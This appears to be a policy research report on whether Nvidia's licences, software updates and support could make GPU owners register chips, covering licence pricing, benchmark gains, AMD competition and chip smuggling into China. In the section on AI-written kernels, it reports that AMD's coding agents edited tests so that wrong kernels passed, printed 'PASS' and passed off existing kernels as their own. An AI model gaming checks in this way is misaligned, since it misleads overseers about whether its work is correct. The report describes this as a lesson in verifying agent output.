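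### Partner status and the next order

That pressure comes from future purchases. Richard Rudometkin gives the clearest account of how a company in the region might think about it. He is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm that supplies Nvidia hardware and has a regional hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new rules were time-consuming for honest customers who had already passed screening, but that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get GPUs approved. This resembles the presumption of approval that CNAS suggested. Rudometkin was expressing a hope, though, and Martin does not describe any formal credit in the remote-access rule for enrolled customers.

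A future order can be worth more than all the services in the earlier table. Suppose a neocloud owns 1,000 chips that cost $30,000 each, plans to buy 1,000 more at the same price, and expects a profit of 20% of the price on each new chip. If refusing to enrol meant losing the whole order, it would lose $6 million in profit, or 20% of what it paid for the chips it already has, compared with a pressure of 9.25% from all the services together. If it could buy half of the new chips from another seller on the same terms, the loss would fall to 10%.

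How close Nvidia's scheme comes to this depends on what partner status brings and what Nvidia does to companies without it. Few companies would enrol for the extra Fleet Intelligence functions that partners get. Priority in the supply of new GPUs would be a much larger benefit, but the reported condition concerns partner status itself, and a provider that can buy through ordinary server makers may be able to do without that status. The announcement of 30 November is broader as worded, because it covers non-US neoclouds whether or not they are partners. Voltgrid News describes it as a condition of buying, but Nvidia said only that it "will require" the tool. To make that a real condition of purchase, Nvidia would need Dell, Supermicro and other companies that sell servers containing its GPUs to turn away customers who have not enrolled.

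Like other conditions of sale, the requirement should work best on firms that expect to buy again. A shell company could enrol, run the agent until its servers passed an inspection, and then remove the agent before shipping the servers to China.

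## Paid software licences on Nvidia GPUs

An owner who doesn't use Fleet Intelligence still gets Nvidia's drivers and CUDA, but Nvidia makes some other GPU functions depend on a licence. Its virtual GPU software slows down when it can't obtain a licence. The published price of Nvidia's AI Enterprise subscription gives a rough idea of how much buyers value its software and support.

### How a virtual machine leases a licence

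A virtual GPU is a share of a physical one. Nvidia's software divides a GPU among several virtual machines (simulated computers that run side by side on one server), so that a single card can serve a group of designers or several small AI programs. Each virtual machine needs a licence. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, it gets one as follows:

1. The operator buys a pool of licences and assigns them to a licence server.
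2. The operator copies a small file, the configuration token, to each virtual machine.
3. When the virtual machine starts, it asks the server for a licence, and the server lends it one from the pool.
4. The virtual machine keeps the licence until it shuts down, and then the licence goes back to the pool.

The lease expires, so a machine that stays on must renew it. In a sample printout dated 17 June 2025, from a virtual machine on an H100, the licence expires the next day.

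A virtual machine without a licence runs at full speed for 20 minutes. After that, according to Nvidia's *Licensing* page, its computing performance falls to an idle level until it gets one. The rules for graphics licences in version 16 of the software were more gradual. After 20 minutes, CUDA programs slowed down and the screen refreshed at most 15 times a second. After 24 hours, the refresh limit fell to three times a second and CUDA stopped working. A machine that had a licence but lost contact with the licence server has seven days by default before it slows down, and full performance returns as soon as it gets a valid licence.

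This penalty is milder than the one in Petrie's design, where a chip without a licence cannot compute at all. An operator with a broken network connection has a week to repair it, and a licensing error does no lasting damage. But the system is poor at establishing who owns a chip or where it is. According to Nvidia's *License Server Overview*, operators can use Nvidia's cloud licence server or run their own on site, even without an internet connection. The client guide suggests keeping one token on a shared drive for many virtual machines to use. In the sample printout, the field for the GPU's serial number reads "N/A". Nvidia's system counts virtual machines, so to support a register of chips, the server would also have to require proof of the physical GPU's identity, such as an attestation report, before lending a licence.

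An owner who doesn't divide the GPU mostly avoids the licence check. According to the cloud software company Rafay, the driver runs ordinary CUDA programs without a licence on a server that has no virtual machines. Companies that train large models normally want thousands of whole GPUs, so virtual GPU licensing affects cloud providers and corporate IT departments more than the clusters that regulators care most about.

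For some uses Nvidia relies on the contract alone. Customers who stream office applications, for example, owe one vApps licence for each simultaneous user, but the software checks for only one. In other cases there is no check, and the standard status command shows the product as licensed whether or not the customer has paid.

Hobbyists have bypassed virtual GPU licensing on their own machines. This gave them the virtual GPU function, but not support from Nvidia's engineers, access to the customer portal, the right to use the software, or any assurance that the next release would still work. These limits may matter little to a hobbyist with one card, but a cloud provider has more at stake. Nvidia's (2026) enterprise software licence prohibits customers from bypassing any technical limitation, lets Nvidia audit them once a year, and removes the usual cap on damages for breaches of its usage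 rules. These terms are a much stronger deterrent to a company with assets that an American court could reach than to one that bought its GPUs from a smuggler.

### What AI Enterprise contains

Nvidia AI Enterprise is a bundle of software and support. The software includes NIMs (ready-to-run packages of AI models), NeMo (tools for building and adapting models) and Run:ai (which shares a cluster's GPUs among jobs). The bundle also includes the licence for dividing a GPU among virtual machines that do AI computing. Graphics licences cost extra, according to an answer on Nvidia's forum (*Does NVIDIA AI Enterprise include vWS, vPC, or vApps licenses*). Subscribers get security patches, new versions and direct access to Nvidia's engineers. Nvidia maintains selected components for up to three years, which suits a bank or hospital that doesn't want to rebuild its systems every few months.

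Much of the software is free in some form. Triton, which serves a model's answers to users, and RAPIDS, a set of data-processing libraries, are part of the bundle but are also open source. In its product terms, Nvidia (2026) also lists free "Community Products", which anyone can download from its public catalogue. Members of its developer programme may use enterprise software for free, but only for evaluation, development and testing. Designated NIMs are free on a PC or workstation with a suitable Nvidia graphics card, provided it doesn't serve multiple users. Companies that pay therefore mainly get permission to use the software in their business, versions that Nvidia will keep maintaining, and support.

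The H100 PCIe, H100 NVL and H200 NVL each come with a five-year software subscription, and the A800 40GB Active comes with a three-year one. The subscription starts 90 days after Nvidia ships the card to the server maker, and Nvidia will not change the date. If a card left Nvidia in January 2024, its five-year subscription runs from about April 2024 to April 2029, however many resellers it passes through. Someone who buys that card second-hand in April 2027 can use the software for two years at most, and only in the server that holds the card.

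Activating these subscriptions requires the card's serial number, so owners already benefit from registering. An owner who doesn't want Nvidia to know about the card can leave the subscription unclaimed, and the card works just as well.

### What the price implies

Nvidia's *Pricing* page gives a list price of $4,500 per GPU for one year. The table compares Nvidia's prices with the $30,000 GPU price assumed in the earlier example.

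| AI Enterprise licence | List price per GPU | Share of a $30,000 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $4,500 | 15% |
| Three years | $13,500 | 45% |
| Five years | $18,000 | 60% |
| Permanent, with five years of support | $22,500 | 75% |
| Three years, education and start-up price | $3,375 | 11.25% |
| Five years, education and start-up price | $4,500 | 15% |

The three-year subscription carries no discount, while the five-year one costs as much as four one-year subscriptions. The five-year subscription would come to 45% of the price of a $40,000 GPU, or 90% of the price of a $20,000 one. In the public cloud, Nvidia charges $1 per GPU for each hour of use, or $8,760 for a year of continuous use, so a yearly subscription is cheaper for anyone who runs a GPU more than about half the time.

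These figures are large compared with the 30% that the earlier example assumed for all services combined, but few big customers are likely to pay list prices. Nvidia offers custom quotes for cloud subscriptions of one to three years, and companies that buy thousands of GPUs can usually negotiate. Many buyers of the bundled cards would probably never have paid $18,000 for the software either, since subtracting that list price from a $30,000 card leaves only $12,000 for the hardware.

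Large owners also have alternatives. At list price, covering 1,000 GPUs costs $4.5 million a year. If an experienced engineer costs a company $180,000 a year, the same money would pay for 25, who could maintain open-source software and work on the company's other problems too. Covering a single server of eight GPUs costs $36,000 a year, a fifth of the cost of one engineer. A small company can't hire someone who knows Nvidia's software as well as Nvidia's own staff for that amount, so support may be worth more to it than the list price.

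Small buyers may also pay more than Nvidia's list price. The American reseller CDW's *NVIDIA AI Enterprise Essentials* advertised one year for $4,764.99, about 6% above it. In Germany, pi3g's *NVIDIA AI Enterprise Subscription Cost in 2026* quotes €5,800 for one year and €17,000 for three, before tax. Nvidia charges qualifying universities and young companies only a quarter of the list price. A start-up in its Inception programme can buy up to 64 one-year subscriptions at that price within 12 months, and buying all 64 would save it $216,000.

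The pressure to register depends on how much more a subscription is worth to a company than it costs, so even an accurate price would not measure it. Suppose Nvidia sold AI Enterprise only to registered owners, and a company that now pays $4,500 a year values it at $6,000 after accounting for the free alternatives. If Nvidia refused to sell to it, the company would lose a service worth $6,000 but save $4,500, for a net loss of $1,500 a year, or 5% of the price of a $30,000 GPU. A company that values the subscription at only $3,000 isn't buying it now and would lose nothing.

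When the subscription comes with the card, the owner has already paid for it, so a refusal to activate it would cost the first company the full $6,000 a year, or 20% of the price of the GPU. Services that a buyer pays for in advance therefore make a much stronger tie than services sold separately. Nvidia weakened this tie when it stopped including AI Enterprise with its newest DGX systems.

These prices don't cover CUDA or the driver, which Nvidia provides for free. An owner could lose far more by going without CUDA and the driver than by going without AI Enterprise, but price lists don't measure that loss.

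### Gaming cards in data centres

Nvidia's free software comes with contract terms too. Around the end of 2017, Nvidia added a clause to the driver licence for its GeForce and Titan graphics cards, which are made for consumers, mainly gamers. The clause banned using the drivers in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Nvidia's reason is clear from the prices that The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) reported at the time. A GeForce GTX 1080 Ti cost $699, while a Tesla V100, Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU, cost more than $9,000, enough to buy 12 of the gaming cards. The V100 was about 20 times as fast at high-precision arithmetic, but a technician at a medical research centre told The Register that much of its researchers' data didn't need such precision.

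Nvidia explained that it had never designed the cards to run around the clock in crowded racks. It told The Register that it did not intend to stop researchers from using them on a smaller scale and would handle other cases individually. Asked what counted as a data centre, a spokesperson described large installations, often with several servers to a rack, that give many users constant access to GPUs.

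The one well-documented case of enforcement involves Sakura Internet, a large Japanese hosting company, which told customers on 21 December 2017 that it was suspending new orders for one line of GPU servers. A machine translation of the announcement, posted on TechPowerUp, mentions the new clause and a written notice that Sakura had received. Sakura dated the licence change to 30 November, but The Register found a stored copy of the licence from 31 December that still lacked the clause.

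Sakura was easy to find because it advertised the servers, but other companies have advertised similar ones since. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the founder of a planned cloud company asked whether renting out GeForce cards was allowed, and pointed to LeaderGPU, iRender and "many others" as similar businesses. Those firms may have private agreements with Nvidia, or Nvidia may have chosen not to pursue them. The clause is still in Nvidia's current GeForce licence, but the driver doesn't appear to check whether it is running in a data centre.

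Sakura's notice referred to the terms for the latest driver. A company that kept an older version presumably kept the older terms too, but went without fixes and support for new cards. A registration clause in a future driver licence would probably not bind companies that kept an older driver either.

### CUDA programs on other chips

Another clause in Nvidia's licence protects the value of CUDA by prohibiting users from taking apart the output of Nvidia's compiler to translate it for a non-Nvidia platform. The compiler turns source code into instructions for an Nvidia GPU. A programmer who has the source code can compile it again with a competitor's tools to run the program on that company's chip. Someone who has only the compiled program needs a translation layer, which converts its instructions for the other chip as the program runs.

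Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024) reports that this clause had been in the online licence since 2021 but attracted attention in March 2024, when a software engineer noticed it in the files that come with CUDA. Tom's Hardware thought the likely targets were ZLUDA, an open-source translation layer, and Chinese chip companies such as Denglin and Moore Threads that advertised ways to run CUDA code. It said recompiling source code remained legal.

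Nvidia had not named any offender or taken further action when TrendForce covered the story. ZLUDA disappeared from public view for a time, but Zuhair reports in *ZLUDA, The Open-Source Library For Running NVIDIA CUDA On AMD GPUs* that the demand behind this came from AMD, Nvidia's competitor, which had earlier taken part in the project. 3DTested's *A project to bring CUDA to non-Nvidia GPUs is making major progress* reports that ZLUDA later returned with new backing and two full-time developers.

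Nvidia has kept the clause in the licence for CUDA 13.3, released in May 2026. Its enterprise licence from the same month is stricter. It bars customers from taking apart the compiler's output for any purpose, and from replacing Nvidia's components with other software that works through the same programming interfaces. An owner without access to Nvidia's updates might want such a replacement.

### Ending a licence

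Nvidia's *EULA* (2026), which covers both CUDA and the driver, lets the company end the agreement if it decides to stop providing the software in a country. The user must then stop using the software and destroy every copy. The enterprise licence lets Nvidia end an agreement, with written notice, when it reasonably judges this necessary to comply with the law. If a government made registration compulsory, Nvidia could presumably use that provision to end the licences of paying customers who refused to register.

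Nvidia can enforce the end of a virtual GPU licence by not renewing it, which slows the software down, but CUDA keeps working after its licence ends unless the user deletes the files. Deleted files are also easy to replace, because the GeForce licence lets anyone copy and redistribute an unmodified Linux driver, and the CUDA licence makes a similar exception for its Linux components. Most AI servers run Linux, so Nvidia would have to withdraw these permissions before it could reserve the software for registered chips.

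## What CUDA and its updates add to a chip, and what can replace them

An owner whom Nvidia cut off would keep part of CUDA's value, because the version already on the server would go on working. The owner would miss out on later versions that can make the same chip faster, and on support for AI models and chips released after the cutoff. How much the owner loses depends on how quickly the software improves and on whether the owner can get the improvements from somebody else.

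Several layers of software sit between an AI model and the chip. Nvidia makes the lowest ones, the driver and CUDA. The next layer is kernels, small programs that each carry out one step of the computation on the GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. They are unrelated to the Linux kernel. Programmers write these GPU kernels in CUDA or in other languages such as Triton, an open project unrelated to Nvidia's Triton server. An inference engine combines many kernels to serve a model to its users. Nvidia's engine is TensorRT-LLM, and the main independent ones are vLLM and SGLang. All three are open source.

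### Faster software on the same chip

The industry consortium MLCommons runs speed tests called MLPerf about twice a year. Companies often enter the same chip in successive rounds with newer software, so the difference between results measures how much speed the software added. In the offline test, the system gets all its requests at once and can process them in whatever order is fastest. In the server test, requests arrive over time and the system has to answer within a time limit.

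Nvidia has published such comparisons for the H100 in 2024, for its Hopper generation up to April 2025 and for the GB300, a newer Blackwell system:

| Chip | AI model in the test | Period | Offline gain | Server gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 2 70B | March to August 2024 | 1.12× | 1.05× |
| Hopper generation | GPT-J | Start of the test to April 2025 | 2.9× | 3.8× |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B | September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.21× | 1.52× |
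| GB300 | DeepSeek-R1 | September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.68× | 2.77× |

The H100 kept improving after August 2024, and by April 2025 its output on Llama 2 70B had risen by up to 1.5 times in a year. The GB300 gained most in the DeepSeek-R1 server test, where each chip went from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Engineers had written faster kernels, merged some of them so that the chip had fewer to run, and spread the work more evenly across the GPUs. The GB300 was new in September 2025, so there was a lot left to improve. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page lists a further gain of up to 1.6 times between April and September 2026, without naming the workload.

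MLPerf entries come from companies that tune their systems for the test, so an ordinary owner may gain less. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reruns its own tests as new software comes out and publishes the settings. Its results vary with the chip's age. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reported that the H200 running TensorRT-LLM gained nothing on DeepSeek-R1 in the four months after October 2025, because it was already close to its theoretical limit. Over the same months, the newer B200 running SGLang doubled its output at some speeds. One SGLang release accounted for much of this kind of gain. In a test listed in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, version 0.5.6 raised output on the same 16 B200s from 508 to 907 tokens a second per GPU.

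"At some speeds" matters because a software update can improve performance when a GPU serves a few people fast but not when it serves many people slowly, or the reverse. An operator has to choose between the two, since a GPU that handles many requests together produces more tokens in total but makes each user wait longer for the next one. Nvidia's claim of a fivefold gain on the GB200 in four months, which IT-Online reprinted, was for work that needs quick replies.

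### Who writes the improvements

Engineers from Nvidia and the open projects work together, so it is hard to divide the credit between them. In 2025 the vLLM team spent several months with Nvidia rewriting old kernels and developing new ones for Blackwell chips, according to vLLM's *SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX* (2025). Nvidia also says it has developed kernels with vLLM, SGLang and FlashInfer, a kernel library. The GB300's 2.77-fold gain on DeepSeek-R1 came from Nebius, a cloud company and Nvidia partner, using Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. In the same MLPerf round, Nvidia's entry for a model that handles images ran on vLLM.

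Comparing inference engines on the same chip gives some idea of what Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, adds. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues found that the B200 ran DeepSeek-R1 clearly faster with TensorRT-LLM than with SGLang when both used 4-bit numbers and split the work across several servers. By August, TensorRT-LLM's lead had disappeared on at least one newer model. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, found that vLLM produced about as much output as TensorRT-LLM on MiniMax M3 and did better when the comparison included how long users waited for the first token.

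TileRT, an engine from the open-source group behind the TileLang programming language, went further than either in single-user speed. A GPU normally starts and stops thousands of separate kernels to answer a request, and the pauses between them add up. TileRT compiles the whole token-generating stage into one program that stays on the GPU. Running the model GLM-5 on eight B200s, it generated 340 tokens a second for a single user, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. The best earlier result at the same numerical precision was 113.6, on the newer B300. TileRT can serve only one request at a time on each server, supports very few models and depends on particular driver versions. Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai nevertheless use it for their premium fast services.

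An unregistered owner can download all of these engines. To keep the improvements from unregistered chips, Nvidia would have to stop publishing TensorRT-LLM and stop giving kernels to vLLM and SGLang. That would slow registered customers who use the open engines and help AMD, which contributes to the same projects. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, recommended that Nvidia assign more engineers to vLLM and SGLang.

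The driver and CUDA would be easier to withhold, and the engines depend on them. The vLLM developers compile each release for particular versions of CUDA, and each version of CUDA needs a sufficiently recent driver. Programs built with CUDA 13 normally need a driver from the 580 series or later. An owner stuck on a 580-series driver could therefore keep installing new releases until the vLLM developers moved to a later generation of CUDA, and perhaps longer by compiling vLLM from source. Withholding drivers would work, but only after a delay that Nvidia does not fully control.

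### A chip frozen for a year

Suppose the owner of a $30,000 H100 stopped all updates to it in April 2024, from the driver to the inference engine, while other owners' H100s got steadily faster until, a year later, they did 1.5 times as much work as the frozen chip. Over the year they would have averaged 1.25 times its output, so the frozen chip would have done 80% as much work as an updated one. If an updated chip's work sold for $15,000 that year, the frozen chip's would have sold for $12,000, a loss of $3,000, or 10% of the purchase price.

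The frozen chip would lose more in the second year. It would start the year at two-thirds of the updated speed, so it would lose $5,000 at the same prices even if nobody improved the software again. The two-year loss would be $8,000, or 27% of the chip's price. The earlier example assumed 15% for drivers, CUDA and firmware over the chip's whole life, which now looks low for an owner who gets no updates at all.

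Few owners would be in that position. If Nvidia withheld only drivers and CUDA, and the open engines still gave the owner 90% of the improvement, the first-year loss would fall from $3,000 to about $300, or 1% of the price. In the earlier formula, S is 10% and r is 0.9.

The chip's age matters as much as r. The owner of an H200 doing the work that SemiAnalysis tested would have lost nothing by skipping four months of TensorRT-LLM updates. A GB300 still running its September 2025 software in April 2026 would have done only 36% as much DeepSeek-R1 server work as an updated one. Owners therefore lose the most from withheld updates in the first year or so of a new generation, and those are also the chips that export controls are mainly meant to track. A smuggler's customer with new Blackwell systems has more reason to want updates than one with old H100s.

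### New models and new chips

The gains so far came from running the same AI model faster. A new model can need kernels that nobody has written yet, and the first version that works may be extremely slow. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X initially ran the model at about 20 tokens a second per GPU on SGLang. SemiAnalysis lists 2,256 tokens a second per GPU 26 days later, after 31 separate improvements. An owner whose software stopped at the first version could have run the model, but at about a hundredth of the speed.

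Nvidia's chips have this problem too. Kimi K3, another large Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters and does not fit on a single B200 server. vLLM could split it across several servers, but until shortly before the August tests it could not do so while using speculative decoding, a technique that guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together. According to Quilici and colleagues, the B200 was much slower than AMD's MI355X on Kimi K3 until vLLM was fixed, although the hardware stayed the same.

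Hopper chips such as the H100 still ran Kimi K3 badly in August 2026. They need kernels written for that model and chip generation, and neither Nvidia nor the vLLM maintainers had made this a priority. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, Hopper is limited more by a lack of people working on these kernels than by the hardware. Registering an H100 would not have helped its owner, because the kernels did not exist for anyone. If Nvidia wrote them, it would normally put them into an open engine, where unregistered owners could get them too. A company could offer such kernels only to registered customers, but so far the effort has gone into public projects. Developers used AgentX, SemiAnalysis's new test, to measure more than 70 improvements to vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and related software.

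Nvidia has a better opportunity when customers buy new chips. A driver has to recognise the chip it controls, so even an owner who has frozen their software needs to get a newer driver from somewhere at least once to use the next generation. They may also need new kernels. Nvidia's Rubin chips use instructions very similar to Blackwell's, which makes old kernels easier to adapt, but AMD's MI455X uses a completely different instruction set from the MI355X. A company that only wants to keep running the same model on its existing H100s needs neither a new driver nor new kernels.

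### What AMD's chips lose without CUDA

Comparing AMD's chips with Nvidia's is another way to estimate how much Nvidia's software adds. AMD's hardware specifications often equal or beat Nvidia's. The MI355X has 1.5 times as much memory as the B200, and the newer MI455X is rated at 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations a second) with 8-bit numbers, against 17.5 for Rubin. If an AMD chip does less work than expected from its ratings, at least some of the difference comes from software.

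SemiAnalysis first compared AMD with NVIDIA in detail in December 2024 and gave AMD no chance of catching up. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) recall in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that AMD's software was broken and that their firm reported more bugs in it than anyone else for many months. In May 2025, after six months of tests, Chen, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* that the winner depended on the task. By July 2026, Shan and colleagues gave AMD a "great chance of success", provided it solved production problems with its new racks and gave its own programmers enough GPUs to test on.

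The AgentX results of August 2026 are more recent still. The test replays real sessions with AI coding agents, which involve very long inputs and many rounds of requests. Quilici and colleagues compared how much work each chip did, often after adjusting for the cost of owning and running it:

| AI model | AMD's MI355X against Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with the B200 running vLLM until 21 August, then behind |
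| Kimi K3 | Ahead of the GB300 per dollar at some response times, using AMD's own engine |
| GLM 5.3 | Ahead per dollar in places with AMD's engine; up to five times as expensive with SGLang |
| MiniMax M3 | Far behind |
| Qwen3.5 397B | More than 20 times slower at one speed setting, with SGLang |

The result for GLM 5.3 on SGLang shows how much software can be worth. At 150 tokens a second for each user, Nvidia's lead was so large that its chips would have produced cheaper tokens even if AMD's had been free, because an operator still pays for electricity and the building. But SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* calls this a snapshot of AMD's software on one engine, and AMD's own engine, ATOM, did much better on the same model. Most AI companies avoid ATOM because it lacks features they need in regular service.

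How AMD compared with the B200 on the MiniMax M3 model depended heavily on the test. In July, Shan and colleagues reported that AMD had caught up. A month later, AMD was far behind on a new test that used long conversations, because its engineers had tuned the software for short, single requests. Until version 7.14, AMD's platform also lacked a function for moving many pieces of data between the GPU and main memory at once.

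Speed comparisons can also miss wrong answers. SemiAnalysis found that some AMD configurations scored close to zero on a set of school mathematics problems until March 2026, although other configurations of the same chips got more than 95% right. AMD fixed that fault, but another still lowered scores from about 94% to 80% when the system handled 64 requests at a time. An owner who moves a business to less mature software has to pay for people who can find such faults, and comparisons of tokens per second leave out that cost.

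Other tests favour AMD. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) measured the MI355X at 1.30 and 1.27 times the B200's speed on two models and 0.86 times on a third. Signal65 also found that the MI355X cost about 40% less to rent, so even on the third model it did about 1.4 times as much work per dollar. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported that a cluster of 512 MI355Xs came first on DeepSeek-R1 in the September 2026 MLPerf round, but Nvidia's largest entries had only 288 GPUs.

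The rental discount may be a better guide to CUDA's value than any single speed test. If customers will pay about two-thirds more to rent a B200 that is often no faster, they presumably value its software, reliability or familiarity. Some of that premium could come from Nvidia's networking, long contracts or a supply shortage, so the full 40% discount probably overstates the value of CUDA alone. This comparison applies to a buyer choosing between new chips. An owner who already has a B200 also has a working copy of CUDA, so Nvidia could not reduce that chip to AMD's level by refusing further updates.

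### Replacements that run on other chips

Most alternatives to CUDA exist to make other companies' chips useful. The open engines and new kernels are the exceptions:

| Replacement | What it does | Use to an unregistered Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|
| ROCm | AMD's counterpart to CUDA | None |
| ZLUDA | Runs compiled CUDA programs on non-Nvidia GPUs | None |
| SCALE | Compiles CUDA source code for AMD GPUs | None in that role |
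| CANN | Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, for its Ascend chips | None |
| vLLM, SGLang, TileRT | Serve models on Nvidia GPUs | Most of the later speed gains |
| AI-written kernels | Speed up particular steps or add new models | Potentially large |

AMD's ROCm is the most developed of the rival platforms, and it has become much easier to use. Since January 2026, vLLM's regular releases have included stable support for it. Before that, AMD users depended on a separate version. Shan and colleagues think AMD's main difficulty is now making features work together, rather than making each one work. For example, splitting a model across servers, using 4-bit numbers and guessing tokens ahead may each work well alone but fail when combined. AMD has made several such combinations work, but it cannot yet count on them for every new model.

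ZLUDA and SCALE save programmers some of the work of moving to AMD, but neither replaces the years of tuning that make a kernel fast on a particular chip. A kernel that Nvidia's engineers designed around the B200's memory may run correctly but slowly on an MI355X. ZLUDA's users also face a legal risk from the licence terms on translating CUDA programs.

Huawei's CANN matters most in China, where Nvidia chips are hardest to buy legally. SemiAnalysis included Huawei's 950DT chip in its study of DeepSeek V4's first weeks, so CANN can run at least some leading models. Like ROCm, it can't replace CUDA on a smuggled H100.

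Rival platforms can still weaken a registration requirement, because an owner who refuses to register can buy its next chips from another vendor. In the earlier example, a neocloud that refused to enrol in Fleet Intelligence lost $6 million in profit on an order of 1,000 Nvidia chips. If it could make $4.5 million by buying AMD chips instead, refusing would cost it only $1.5 million, or 5% of what it had paid for its existing chips. Large buyers are already choosing rival platforms. Anthropic has announced that it will deploy two gigawatts of AMD's chips, according to Shan and colleagues. A regulator could ask AMD to set the same condition, since it is also an American company under the same export controls, but Huawei is outside that system.

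### Kernels written by AI

AI models that write kernels can help an Nvidia owner directly. The owner does not need Nvidia to release a faster kernel if a coding agent can produce one with the version of CUDA already on the machine. Shan and colleagues describe AMD's attempt to do this on a large scale. Its system has two main parts, an agent called GEAK that writes and tunes kernels, and a program called Hyperloom that directs the work:

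1. Hyperloom runs a model and records how long each kernel takes.
2. It picks the kernels that hold the rest up.
3. GEAK and other agents write and test new versions of them.
4. Hyperloom runs the whole model with the old kernel and then with the new one, and accepts the new one only if the whole model gets faster.

The last step matters because a kernel can be much faster in isolation but hardly change the total running time. If a kernel takes 10% of that time, doubling its speed saves only 5%. In one verified case on the MI355X, GEAK rewrote a matrix multiplication that was slowing token generation, and the whole model ran 21.8% faster. Its gains stopped at about 10% on the kernels that models such as DeepSeek's use to divide work among specialised parts.

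Checking the results took a surprising share of the engineering. Agents edited the tests so that wrong kernels would pass, so AMD undid any changes they made to the test files. It also built a detector for programs that simply print "PASS", and banned certain libraries so that an agent could not call an existing fast kernel and present it as its own. At one point GEAK itself was timing the original kernel instead of the agent's version. A verified gain of 21.8% is good evidence that the method can work, but we can't tell from one success how many attempts failed or how many errors the tests missed.

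SemiAnalysis has used general coding agents for similar work on both companies' chips. When a new model comes out, an agent finds the published instructions, starts the tests and tries to repair whatever breaks. Agents repaired a kernel that DeepSeek V4 Pro needed in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, and made other repairs that let MiniMax M3 run on AMD hardware. The team had the equivalent of two and a half engineers, and Shan and colleagues doubt that it could have worked at this pace three to six months earlier. People still guided the agents, and vLLM's maintainers helped get the repairs into its public code.

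If an agent found a 21.8% improvement for the frozen H100 in the earlier example, its owner would recover a little under half of the 50% gain that other owners had received, without any help from Nvidia. The owner of 1,000 chips has plenty of hardware for agents to test on, which AMD's own programmers lack. A kernel is a file, so that owner can also share it, and one improved kernel could speed up every unregistered H100 that runs the same model.

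According to SemiAnalysis, agents speed up tuning when engineers have already worked out the general design, but new designs like TileRT's still need expert judgement. AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so an agent can read and change more of AMD's software than of Nvidia's. To run on an Nvidia GPU, even a kernel written in Triton has to go through Nvidia's closed assembler and then be started by Nvidia's driver software.

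An agent working on an unregistered Nvidia chip can therefore recover speed and add support for new models if the owner keeps a working driver and compiler. The agent cannot update the firmware, because the chip accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia.

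## Smuggled Nvidia chips in China, run without vendor support

China probably has several hundred thousand Nvidia accelerators that run without Nvidia's help. Smugglers brought them in despite US export controls, and Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace them there. The amount their owners spend to manage without vendor support is the most direct evidence of what that support is worth. It is weaker evidence of whether owners would register their chips to get support, because nobody has offered these owners that deal, and most would risk losing their chips if they accepted it.

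### What Nvidia refuses to provide

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips had illegally entered China (Newsio, *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a losing proposition*, 2025). An Nvidia spokesperson replied that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because the company serviced only authorised products (Export Compliance Daily, *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year*, 2025). In May 2026 Nvidia called diversion "a recipe for failure" as systems become larger and more complex (Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026). Two months later it added that diverted products would have "no service, support, or updates" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia employee implicated in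 escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*).

Owners of smuggled Nvidia chips can still get most updates, though Nvidia can truthfully say that it won't deliver them. Someone with a smuggled H100 can download the public driver and CUDA files, and if Nvidia blocked downloads from China, a contact abroad could fetch them. DGX firmware is harder to get, but a copy from another owner works just as well.

Nvidia also has reasons to make smuggled chips sound useless. Such statements may put off buyers, and they suggest to US lawmakers that the problem is self-limiting. When Nvidia made the first such statement, members of both parties had already introduced bills to require location tracking.

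### How many chips, and who runs them

The most careful recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A faster chip, such as the B200, counts as more than one H100-equivalent. The central estimate in physical chips was 466,000.

Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. That gave a median of about 530,000. It then multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each seemed to sell and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which gave about 700,000. The final figure combines the two estimates. Its largest source of uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is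 detected, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

The largest case involves Supermicro servers. US authorities arrested the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, in March 2026 over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. Epoch counts about 80,000 chips in this case, although the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China.

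A smaller discovery came in October 2026, when the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 B300s, the top version of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Nvidia responded that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket". By Epoch's numbers, that is fair worldwide, where smuggled chips made up about 3% of AI computing power, but in China they made up roughly a third.

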